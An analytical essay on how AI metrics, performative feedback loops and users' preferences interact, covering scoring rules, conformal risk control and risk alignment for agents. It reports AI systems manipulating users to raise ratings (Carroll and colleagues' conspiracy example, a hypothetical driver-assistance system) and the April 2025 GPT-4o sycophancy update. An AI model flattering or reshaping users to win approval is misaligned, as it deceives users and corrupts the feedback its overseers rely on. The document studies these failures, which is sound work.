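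The designer rarely knows how *D* will respond, so in practice she retrains repeatedly. Each time, she collects data while the current model is in use, fits the best model to them and releases it. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

The paper's simplest example is a biased coin, and the same reasoning applies to loans. Suppose 60% of a group of applicants would default if the bank predicted 50%, and each percentage point the bank adds to its prediction raises the real rate by 0.2 points. The bank sees that 60% default and retrains its model to predict 60%, and then 62% default. It retrains again, and 62.4% default. The process settles at 62.5%, where the bank's predictions are exactly right but more people default than at the start.

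If the loss is the squared error, predicting about 66.7% would give the bank a lower performative risk than the stable prediction. Only 63.3% of these applicants would then default, so the prediction would be too high, but outcomes further from 50–50 are easier to predict, and this reduces the loss by more than the overestimate adds. A bank that fully understood its own influence could therefore improve its score by making these applicants more likely to default.

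In this example, each round of retraining cuts the distance to the stable point to a fifth, from 2.5 percentage points to 0.5 and then 0.1, as it would with a *g* of 0.2. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version for losses that are smooth and curve upwards strongly enough. Each round multiplies the distance by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the distance shrinks if that ratio is below 1. *ε* measures how much the data change when the model changes, *β* how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and *γ* how strongly the loss curves. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts, and the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

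However, retraining can still settle when the model's influence is strong. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that if part of the pattern in the data stays the same whatever the model does, retraining with suitable regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) converges to the direction of that stable part, however large the model's influence is by comparison.

These results concern the link between a system and the data people generate, and they keep the loss fixed throughout, so the bank always treats a default as equally bad. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes an extension that comes closer to the fourth step of the loop. In this work, inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust in a model, and so change its influence on them. Retraining still converges under suitable assumptions, but a process can converge on an outcome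 that nobody would have chosen, as in the example of the bank's applicants.

### When a system can change the person who judges it

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change how people score them. In its model, a person's "cognitive state" determines how she scores the system's actions. Each action can change that state, the outside world or both.

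In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob objects to the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. If there are at least three rounds, a system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases where the change is irreversible. If a person will give higher average scores after the change than the system could ever earn before it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

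By the same reasoning, a driver-assistance system trained on drivers' ratings could raise them by making drivers more tolerant of late warnings, if that were easier than warning them earlier. This could happen without anyone intending it if the training rewarded high ratings over a long period and the system could influence drivers' expectations.

Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that optimises only one step ahead will recommend clickbait, because the user clicks immediately and loses trust only later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

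Scoring everything by the person's original preferences can also fail. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his preferences, the system would work to keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more of the same. This is a problem for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to revise a metric regularly, since the system may already have changed the person who revises it.

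Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and conclude that each either encourages influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one allows the system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. For Bob, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

These examples are constructed, so they show that an incentive can exist but not how often real systems act on it. The term "cognitive state" also covers beliefs and emotions, not just preferences, so the mathematics would be the same whether Bob changed what he values or only what he thinks is true.

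### When people adopt the metric as their goal

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple who used step counters on holiday. They turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

Nguyen calls this value capture. Someone has rich or still-forming values, and her surroundings offer a simplified expression of them, often a number. Then, as Nguyen says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), "the simplified version takes over" and, unaltered, comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life.

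People can use a metric without undergoing value capture. A walker who checks after a few months whether counting steps has made her feel better, and drops the counter if it hasn't, is still in charge of her own goals. Nguyen also describes a subtler form of value capture, in which a person keeps her stated values but applies them through the metric. An academic may sincerely say he cares about truth but judge each of his papers by its citations. A hospital manager could likewise say she cares about patients but judge every sepsis alarm by its recall.

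Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the rankings of US law schools by the magazine *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions and students had to work out what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most schools reorganised themselves around the ranking formula, which gives most weight to entrants' grades and test scores and to graduates' employment. Nguyen distinguishes the schools' motives from the students'. A school that kept its old mission lost places in the ranking, then donations and applicants, so its administrators had reason to pursue a higher ranking even if their values never changed. Most students, judging by their online discussions, seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake.

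The schools changed their behaviour while their preferences stayed fixed. The students changed their goal, which is a deeper change but not in itself a change in risk attitude, though it could lead to one. Suppose the manager's alarm has a recall of 75%, and she now cares only about whether it reaches a target of 80%. She could choose an update that will certainly raise recall to 76%, or one that will give either 65% or 81% with equal probability. The second has a lower average, 73%, and a wider spread, but only it might reach the target, so she may take that gamble even though the patients bear the risk.

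### An update that made a team worse

Each of the experiments and cases that follow covers only one or two links in the loop. To cover the whole loop, researchers would have to assign different metrics at random, measure people's beliefs and risk attitudes before and after long use of the resulting systems, and then observe which metric those people ask for next.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, paid online workers to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents each time they accepted correct advice and lost 16 cents each time they accepted wrong advice. They could instead have the answer worked out without Marvin, but they earned nothing for doing so. Always accepting the advice would also earn nothing on average, so workers could make money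 only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. Teams did better if the new version made no new kinds of error, but if it made errors where the old one had been reliable, they did worse than teams that had received no update, because the workers had to relearn when to trust it. A designer who compared the two versions by accuracy would have released the harmful update.

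Workers were exposed to more risk because, after the system changed, they still relied on what they had learned about the old version. The payoffs stayed the same, and nothing in the result suggests that workers became more willing to take risks.

Ordinary retraining can easily produce updates of this kind. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 cases to predict deaths in hospital, and another on 5,000. The AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new model was right on only 40% of the cases that the old one had got right. They propose adding a penalty to the training loss for errors that the old model didn't make. In their tests, this often made the new model more compatible with the old one with little loss of performance, but full compatibility reduced performance substantially.

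### Bias that grows between people and AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to showing one full cycle of the feedback loop. Fifty people saw each group of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether it was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these answers classified groups as more sad 65% of the time.

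A new set of participants then judged faces, saw the program's answer after each of their own, and could change their minds. They had said "more sad" 50% of the time before they used the program. By the last block of trials, they had learned its bias and said "more sad" 61% of the time in the first answer they gave on each trial, before seeing the program's.

When people replaced the program in the chain, the bias didn't grow. Participants changed their answer in 33% of the cases where the program disagreed with them, but in only 11% when another person did. Part of the effect came from the label, since the bias reached only 55% when the researchers told participants that the program was a human.

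The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When trained on labels that were correct except for a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the 3 points. With random labels and the same tilt, it classified every group as sad, because always guessing the slightly more common answer matched the most labels and so gave it the best score.

Measured from 50%, the bias was 3 points in the first group of people, 15 in the program and 11 in the last group. In the toy model, this would correspond to a *g* of nearly 4. But Glickman and Sharot did not train a second program on the last group's answers, so it is unknown whether another turn would have amplified the bias again. The change was also in how people judged faces, which counts as a change in beliefs. The participants placed no bets, and the experiment did not measure their willingness to take risks.

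Another of their experiments supports a more hopeful view. People estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, with help from an algorithm. An accurate algorithm improved their own estimates as much as a biased one distorted them, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. If people notice good influence more readily than bad, users' accounts of how a system has affected them will be too favourable.

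### Trading apps and risky trades

Financial regulators have tested whether an app's design changes how people trade. In a 2022 study, the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) gave 2,430 people $10,000 each in play money. Those who also received points for buying and selling made 39% more trades, although the points were worth almost nothing.

*Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), randomly assigned over 9,000 people to a plain trading app or to one with an added feature.

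| Feature | Number of trades | Share of trades in risky investments |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent notifications | +11% | +8% |
| Points and a prize draw | +12% | +6% |

Flashing prices and a leaderboard of successful traders had no statistically significant effect on the number of trades. None of the four features made the final portfolio significantly riskier.

Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the features must have caused the differences in trading. But people could have traded differently without becoming more willing to take risks. The notifications appeared every 15 seconds and mentioned only the riskier investments, so they may simply have drawn attention to those investments. If people had become more willing to take risks, one might also have expected them to finish with riskier portfolios. In an earlier FCA survey of 3,000 app users, those whose apps had more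 of these features were more likely to hold investments that might exceed their own appetite for risk. This also suggests a gap between what people did and what they were comfortable with, though the survey couldn't establish that the features caused it.

The effects vary by feature. The OSC's *Gamification Revisited*, a trial with 3,509 people, found that a leaderboard unexpectedly reduced trading by 14%. A feed of other users' posts and a button for copying a successful trader both shifted trades towards the stocks they promoted. According to the trade news site TradeInformer, a further OSC study found that showing people a score for how well they had diversified led to more balanced portfolios. An app designer who judged features by trading volume would keep the points, while one who judged them by diversification would keep the score, so their customers would carry different risks.

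These effects are harder to measure with real money. In *Playing the market*, Gathergood and colleagues examined customers' trading records and found that large losses were 4.8 percentage points more common on apps with many engagement features than on apps with few, after allowing for demographics. They warn that this is an association, because people who like to gamble may choose such apps in the first place.

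### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows how quickly user approval can mislead a designer. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how this happened.

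The update added a new reward to the training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, results on the standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy to settle the matter, and it released the update based on the users' reaction.

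OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

The case covers the links from metric to system and from experience to the next metric. OpenAI changed its beliefs about its metric and corrected it within days, which in the toy model would be a *g* below 1. Its account doesn't establish that users became more willing to take risks, and four days would have been a short time for that. Users may have acted on bad advice because they believed it, which would be a change in their beliefs rather than in their willingness to take risks.

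Longer exposure to sycophantic answers may have larger effects. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, which found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, and increased their trust in the AI, preference for it and dependence on it. If that is right, when a designer asks such users which model they prefer, they will choose the sycophantic one.

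### Objections to the loop

None of these experiments demonstrates a change in people's attitudes to risk, so an economist who accepts all the findings could still be right that those attitudes are stable. But people can end up bearing more risk even when their attitudes haven't changed, as the workers studied by Bansal and colleagues did.

The next metric can also change even if nobody's preferences do. The driver may stop watching because she thinks the car errs once in 500 hours. The carmaker knows that the true figure is once in 100 and assumes that she knows it too. It concludes from her behaviour that an unwatched mistake costs her less than 100 units, though she would put the cost at 300. A metric based on the carmaker's estimate would give crashes less than a third of the weight she gives them. The carmaker could avoid this misjudgment by asking drivers how often they think the car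 errs.

One objection is that the change is legitimate learning. People should rely more on a system that has proved reliable, and nurses should respond differently to an alarm once they know how often it is right. This objection is largely correct about beliefs, which can be checked by comparing, for example, the driver's estimate of the car's error rate with its record. If she thinks the car errs once in 500 hours but it errs once in 100, her belief is wrong, even if her inference was reasonable.

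There is no such record for values. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's story can be retold to make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics, so no formula applied to the scores alone could distinguish education from manipulation. Nguyen's distinction is more useful in practice. A person who still sometimes asks whether the metric serves her wider goals, and who could drop it, has better grounds for calling the change her own. This isn't conclusive, because the system may have changed her wider goals too.

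Competition can reinforce a bad metric, even though a company whose metric produces harmful products should lose customers to one with a better metric. The users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic model before its release liked it, so competition for their approval would have favoured it. OpenAI's quick reversal does show that companies respond when they notice a problem. Among law schools, competition enforced the metric because the schools that ignored the ranking lost applicants.

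Competition limits harm best when customers bear the harm themselves, can see it and can trace it to the product. A trader who loses money after a year of notifications may blame the market rather than the product. A pedestrian hit by a car whose driver had stopped watching the road is not the carmaker's customer, and can put pressure on the company only through the courts or legislation.

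## Training in users' preferences or applying them afterwards

Two hospitals that buy the same alarm may disagree about how bad a miss is, and either may change its mind after a year of use. A designer can build one set of preferences into the training loss, for example by making each missed case count fifty times as much as a false alarm. Alternatively, she can train the model to give good probabilities and let users apply their own weighting of errors and attitude to risk. The second approach lets one model serve many users but requires more work from them.

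### One forecast, two decisions

To train a model to give good probabilities, a designer needs a loss that rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe. A scoring rule sets a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the chance is *q* minimizes the expected penalty by stating *q*, and strictly proper if stating anything else raises the expected penalty.

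The Brier score is strictly proper. If the chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on *p*, and the squared term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The log loss is also strictly proper, but the absolute error, which is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, is not. If the chance is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected absolute error of 0.18, while a forecast of 0% has one of 0.10, so a model trained on this loss would learn to forecast 0% for every unlikely event.

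Suppose a calibrated model gives a patient a 10% chance of sepsis, and two users with different cost ratios see the forecast. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

| | Cost ratio 50 | Cost ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for an alert | about 2% | 20% |
| Expected cost of an alert | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected cost of silence | 5 | 0.4 |
| Better choice | Alert | No alert |

Users can apply their attitudes to risk in the same way. Suppose a needless inspection costs a workshop €100, an unexpected breakdown costs €900, and correct decisions cost nothing. A risk-neutral owner should inspect the machine when the chance of a breakdown is above 10%. An owner with an exponential utility function and a risk aversion of 0.002 per euro should inspect above about 4%, because the larger loss hurts her more than nine times as much as the smaller one. At a forecast of 7%, only the second owner should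 inspect, although both face the same costs and believe the same forecast.

If the designer of the sepsis model had weighted misses fifty times as heavily as false alarms, the ideal model would report about 85% for the patient with a 10% risk. The first user could apply a 50% cutoff and reach the same decision as before. The second would overestimate the risk if she took 85% for a probability, but if she knew the weighting she could work back to 10%. Both approaches can therefore lead to the same decisions when learning is perfect, but they differ in what an imperfect model learns.

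### When preference-free training does at least as well

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) treats training as a trade-off. A model lowers its loss by making finer distinctions between cases, but these distinctions take data, computing capacity and training time. The loss determines how much each distinction is worth.

Let *H*(*q*) be the lowest expected loss that a forecaster with belief *q* can achieve. For the Brier score it is *q*(1 − *q*), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Because *H* is curved this way, a model can lower its expected loss by separating high-risk cases from low-risk ones. Gans's main assumption, the diminishing value of information, is that building preferences into the loss flattens the curve, so that finer distinctions reduce the loss by less. Formally, the new *H* minus the old *H* must be a convex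 function. He also assumes that the two trained models are comparable, meaning that one is at least as informative as the other overall, rather than each being better at a different kind of distinction.

Under these assumptions, the model trained with built-in preferences gives probabilities closer to the average. Suppose 10% of patients are ill and a clinic has a cost ratio of 6, which makes its threshold about 14%. A preference-free model gives half the patients a 2% probability of illness and the other half 18%. The clinic flags the 18% group, which produces 41 false alarms and one miss per 100 patients, for a total cost of 47. A model with built-in preferences gives half the patients 7% and the other half 13%. Both are below the threshold, so the clinic flags nobody and misses all ten ill patients, for a total cost of 60. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the total cost would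 be 64.5 if the clinic flagged the 13% group and 90 if it flagged everyone.

Users can ignore distinctions they don't need but can't recover ones the model never learned. Training without preferences is therefore at least as good as building preferences in for every user who maximises expected utility, whatever their costs or level of risk aversion. This includes the user whose preferences the designer would have built in.

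The proof covers yes-or-no outcomes and users who rely on the forecast alone. Extending it to a doctor who combines the forecast with her own examination requires a stronger condition. The main assumption can also fail. For log loss that weights misses and false alarms separately, it holds at every probability only if neither weight is above 1. A designer who weights false alarms at 1 and misses at 50 breaks this condition, and her weighting could in principle make the model more informative. The overall scale matters because doubling both weights makes learning more worthwhile relative to the resources it takes.

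Experiments give some support to the practical advice. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to find several conditions in chest X-rays, and counted errors on one chosen condition 99 times as heavily as errors on the others. They trained some networks with these weights. They trained others without them and adjusted the predictions afterwards. They judged both groups of networks by the weighted loss and by the value of the resulting decisions. The table gives averages over five runs.

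| Condition | Weighted loss: weights in training → weights afterwards | Value of decisions: weights in training → weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 → 0.749 | 0.292 → 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 → 0.383 | 0.333 → 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 → 0.211 | 0.597 → 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 → 0.347 | 0.355 → 0.363 |

Networks trained without the weights had a lower weighted loss for all four conditions than networks trained on that loss. Autor and colleagues explain that when one condition counts 99 times as much, a network can do well by predicting it confidently whatever the image contains, and learning to tell images apart reduces the loss little further. Unweighted training did better even for pneumonia, which appeared in only about 0.3% of the training data, even though such an imbalance might lead it to neglect the rare class.

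However, the decisions, which are what matter to a hospital, improved for only two of the four conditions. The researchers also report each run at the point where it did best on the test images, which makes both methods look better than they are. The experiment doesn't directly test Gans's theorem either, since the networks sorted images into more than two classes.

### Users who do not apply the best rule

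The separation result assumes that users turn probabilities into the right actions without difficulty. Gans cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received AI probabilities and were told that these were well calibrated. Many overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. Radiologists working with the AI did so badly that the researchers recommended giving many cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

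Gans models this by charging users for attention, in proportion to how much information they process. They can also ignore the tool. If users would consult either version, built-in preferences are better when

price of attention > value lost in decisions / information spared

A less informative model can make users' decisions worse, but it also gives them less information to process. A busy nurse has little attention to spare, so a crude signal may serve her better than a precise probability. She might even ignore the probability and use the crude signal.

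This reversal holds only if the interface must show the model's output unchanged. A designer could train for probabilities and then show the nurse three risk bands or a recommended action, which would take less of her attention without making the model learn less. Gans makes this point himself, and it considerably weakens the case for weighted training. Somebody still has to set the bands, but changing them is much easier than retraining a model.

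The designer can also train the model for the way people use its advice. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, simulated a user who either accepts a model's recommendation or solves the task herself. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. In the main experiments she always solves the task correctly, but doing so takes 0.5 off her score, leaving 0.5. Accepting a recommendation with confidence *h* scores 2*h* − 1 on average, so she accepts when the confidence is at least 75%. Below that she solves the task herself, so the model's accuracy on those tasks doesn't affect the team's score.

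The researchers trained one set of models on log loss and another on the team's expected payoff. The results below are for a linear model that predicts deaths in hospital.

| | Trained on log loss | Trained on team payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.1% | 87.7% |
| Expected payoff, using the model's stated confidence | 0.694 | 0.760 |
| Payoff achieved | 0.800 | 0.765 |

Across six datasets and two types of model, expected payoff rose in ten of twelve comparisons, but the payoff achieved fell in all eight comparisons on real data. A model can raise expected payoff by stating correct answers with more confidence, without helping the user make better decisions. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but defend expected payoff as the standard guide to decisions under uncertainty. An exhaustive search on simplified data showed that poor optimisation wasn't the only cause of the mismatch.

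The study simulates a rational user who trusts the stated confidence, so it can't show what happens when users decide badly. It does show another way separation can fail. On one artificial dataset, where a linear model couldn't classify every cluster of cases correctly, team training raised both payoffs. The model trained on log loss had gained accuracy on cases that the user would redo anyway. Each model was better at different distinctions, so Gans's comparability assumption presumably fails, and training for the user's behaviour helped even a rational user.

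### Forecasts for unknown users

A designer who publishes forecasts may never learn who acts on them, and a good Brier score doesn't protect all of these users. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 100% risk, but gives another 9,000 a 1% risk when their true risk is 4%. Its Brier score is about 0.035, much better than the 0.118 it would get by giving everyone the overall rate of 13.6%. But a user who considers a missed case 50 times as bad as a false alarm would ignore the 9,000 patients and miss 360 cases, which is as bad for her as 18,000 false alarms. With the overall rate, she would have flagged everyone, missing no cases and raising 8,640 false alarms.

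Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) prove in *U-Calibration* that forecasts can do well on any single scoring rule and still leave some user badly off in this way. A user's regret is the amount by which her total payoff over a long series of forecasts falls short of what she would have earned if every forecast had been the overall rate. U-calibration error is the forecaster's largest regret across all proper scoring rules with bounded penalties.

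If this error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, each user's average regret per forecast shrinks towards zero, provided her payoffs are bounded and she always picks the action that would be best if the forecast were right. The paper gives a randomised method whose expected error grows only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Ordinary calibration also protects all these users, but no method can guarantee that calibration error grows that slowly.

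The guarantee makes no assumption about how outcomes arise, so a shift in the data doesn't break it. But the overall rate is a low standard, which a forecaster can meet without knowing anything about individual patients. The guarantee also doesn't cover people who distrust the forecasts, and it is of little use to someone who acts on only one of them.

Omniprediction is a stricter standard, which *Omnipredictors* (2021) defines for a family of losses and a class of comparison models. A model is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the family, users can convert its probabilities into actions whose expected loss is almost as low as that of the best model in the class. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) notes that the conversion depends on the loss but needs no further training or data. A hospital could therefore change its cost ratio without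 going back to the supplier.

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) cites a proof that efficient omnipredictors exist for convex losses. One way to build them is multicalibration, which requires the predicted probabilities to be right on average within each of many overlapping groups. The guarantee covers average loss on the distribution the training data came from, so it can fail when the patient population changes. If every model in the comparison class is poor, an omnipredictor can be poor too. Even when a hospital's average loss is low, the forecast for an individual patient can be very bad.

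### Letting the user set an error limit

Some users find it easier to say how much error they will tolerate than to state a cost ratio. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe how to adjust a finished model to such a limit. The designer needs a setting that makes the model more cautious, such as a lower threshold, and a set of *n* cases with known outcomes. If *α* is the user's limit and *B* the largest possible loss on one case, the designer chooses the least cautious setting for which

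(total loss on the *n* cases + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Suppose a hospital wants to miss at most 10% of sepsis cases and has records of 99 patients who had sepsis. Each miss counts as a loss of 1. The hospital lowers the threshold until the model misses no more than nine of the 99, because (9 + 1)/100 is 10%. With eight or fewer records, even zero misses would not satisfy the inequality, so the method would flag everyone.

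The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next case is at most *α*. It holds for any model, however bad, on three main conditions. The old and new cases must be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population in no meaningful order. The loss must have an upper bound and must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The most cautious setting must satisfy the user's limit of *α*.

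According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this guarantee is an average over both the new case and the random choice of calibration cases. A hospital that calibrates once may therefore get a setting that misses more than 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% and the standard deviation 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit. The guarantee also allows the model to miss 5% of cases in adults and 30% in children, as long as the overall average is within the limit.

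If the new patients differ from the old ones, the limit no longer holds. The paper bounds the extra loss by an amount that grows with the difference between the two populations, but a hospital will rarely know that difference. If the mix of patients has changed but the risk for each type of patient has not, the designer can restore the limit by reweighting the old cases.

The method doesn't limit false alarms. A hospital that sets a 10% limit on misses might find that it has to flag half its patients. It can't combine both errors into one loss and limit that, because lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so the combined loss can rise as the threshold falls. The paper proves that the expected loss can then come close to its maximum, whatever limit the user chose. One remedy assigns each case the largest loss it would have at the chosen threshold or any lower one. That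 is useless here, because the lowest threshold flags every healthy patient, so each would count as a false alarm whatever threshold the hospital chose.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes this condition. It shows that the original proof depends on stability, meaning roughly that leaving out one case doesn't much change the result, so other stable methods can have similar guarantees. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) extends the idea to systems that act, using a setting that controls which actions they tend to take.

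The user may also care about the spread of losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to limit a quantile of the loss, for example to keep the loss within a set limit in at least 95% of cases. They leave open whether the tail average can be guaranteed in the same way.

### Agents that act for a user

Language models raise the same question of whether to train preferences in or apply them afterwards. Gans treats tuning on human ratings of a model's answers as a way of training preferences in. Tuning helps if all users want the same thing and the ratings measure it. But if some users want more caution and others more detail, a heavily tuned model mostly produces answers that suit the average rater. Gans proves that a system could then do better by keeping a varied set of answers and selecting one for each user. His comparison assumes that the system always finds the best available answer,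 which in practice would take many attempts and a reliable way to score them.

An agent that books, buys or negotiates may never show its user a probability, so she can't apply her own threshold. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give the example of Nate and Kate, who both value a popular restaurant more than twice as highly as a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of a table at the popular one and are sure of a table at the other. Nate takes the chance and Kate doesn't. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't choose correctly for both.

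The report describes two ways to design such an agent. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should copy her attitude to risk, so Nate's assistant would gamble and Kate's would not. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a product for achieving good outcomes, and its developer fixes its attitude to risk or allows only a narrow range. Human agents vary similarly. A personal assistant largely follows the client's instructions, while a lawyer must also follow professional rules that the client can't waive. A designer who chooses between these designs also answers Thoma's question of whose point of view should guide a machine.

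A proxy agent needs good evidence of its user's attitude to risk, and Clatterbuck and colleagues find that some common sources are much less reliable than others. People's hypothetical choices between gambles don't predict their actual choices, and different ways of presenting the gambles give inconsistent results. A short quiz about imaginary lotteries would therefore be a poor basis for an agent that spends real money. The same concern applies to metric elicitation, which also relies on hypothetical choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose starting with a general classification of users by risk attitude.

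They also argue that real people rarely maximise expected utility. In an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases, taking the riskier option means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Someone who maximised expected utility would make both exchanges or neither, unless she was indifferent between the options.

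The separation result covers only users who maximise expected utility, which a person with Allais's pattern of choices doesn't do. She can still apply her own decision rule to a good probability, but Gans's proof doesn't show that a more informative forecast will serve her at least as well as a less informative one.

### When the user's choice endangers others

Suppose an agent can take a shortcut that saves its user 10 but has a 1% chance of causing her a loss of 100 and a stranger a loss of 2,000. On average the user gains 9, so even a fairly cautious user would accept. With the stranger's loss included, the average result is a loss of 11. A proxy agent that matched the user's attitude to risk perfectly would still take the shortcut, because the stranger's loss doesn't enter her calculation.

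Users of a simple alarm can also put others at risk. A ward that asks for an alert whenever a patient's risk reaches 1% may use up the time of an emergency team it shares with other wards. If each ward sets its threshold on the model's probabilities only by how bad each kind of error is for that ward, none has a reason to count the patients elsewhere who wait longer.

Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that agents matched to reckless users could be a serious threat, and that nobody might be accountable for the harm these agents do. When strangers bear much of the risk, this is a strong reason to treat a system as an off-the-shelf tool. The proxy model seems better when the user bears nearly all of the risk, as with a restaurant booking.

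Designers can combine the two models by letting users choose within fixed limits. Conformal risk control is one way to do this, because it can handle several limits at once. The designer finds the setting that each limit requires and uses the most cautious one. For example, a regulator could limit a delivery robot's expected harm to pedestrians while the owner limits damage to the goods. The owner could then make the robot more careful than the regulator requires, but not less careful.

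This works only if caution reduces both kinds of harm. A robot that moves more slowly may protect both pedestrians and goods, but a car that brakes earlier for pedestrians may be hit from behind more often. When making one person safer makes another less safe, no single setting is the most cautious for both, and someone has to decide whose safety to put first.

### Reporting several metrics at once

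A supplier who doesn't want to choose one metric can report several, which can expose weaknesses that a single figure would hide. If Bansal and colleagues had published only expected payoffs, team training would have appeared to improve their hospital model. The other two figures show that the model became slightly less accurate and achieved less for the team. A hospital that sees all three figures still has to choose between the models, and the metrics don't all rank them the same way.

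When no model is best on every metric, a buyer might set a minimum for each metric to avoid weighing them against each other. In the screening example, model A had a recall of 90% and a precision of 9%, while model B had 60% and 37.5%. If a clinic requires a recall of 85% and a precision of 30%, both models fail. The clinic would have to lower its recall requirement to accept B or its precision requirement to accept A, so it has to decide which metric matters more. If both models had passed, it would still have needed a way to choose between them.

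Counting how many metrics each model wins has the same problem, because whoever chooses the metrics can influence the result without stating any weights. Model B beats model A on accuracy, precision and specificity, and A beats B on recall and balanced accuracy, so B wins by three to two. But B wins on those three metrics largely because it raises fewer false alarms. Dropping specificity would produce a tie, and adding the F1 score instead would make it four to two.

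Reporting several metrics is most useful when it leaves the decision to people who know the consequences, much as preference-free training does. The clinic can then apply its own weights and should write them down. A committee that chooses A over B because of their errors implicitly treats a miss as at least 26.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If the committee states that figure, nurses and patients can challenge it.
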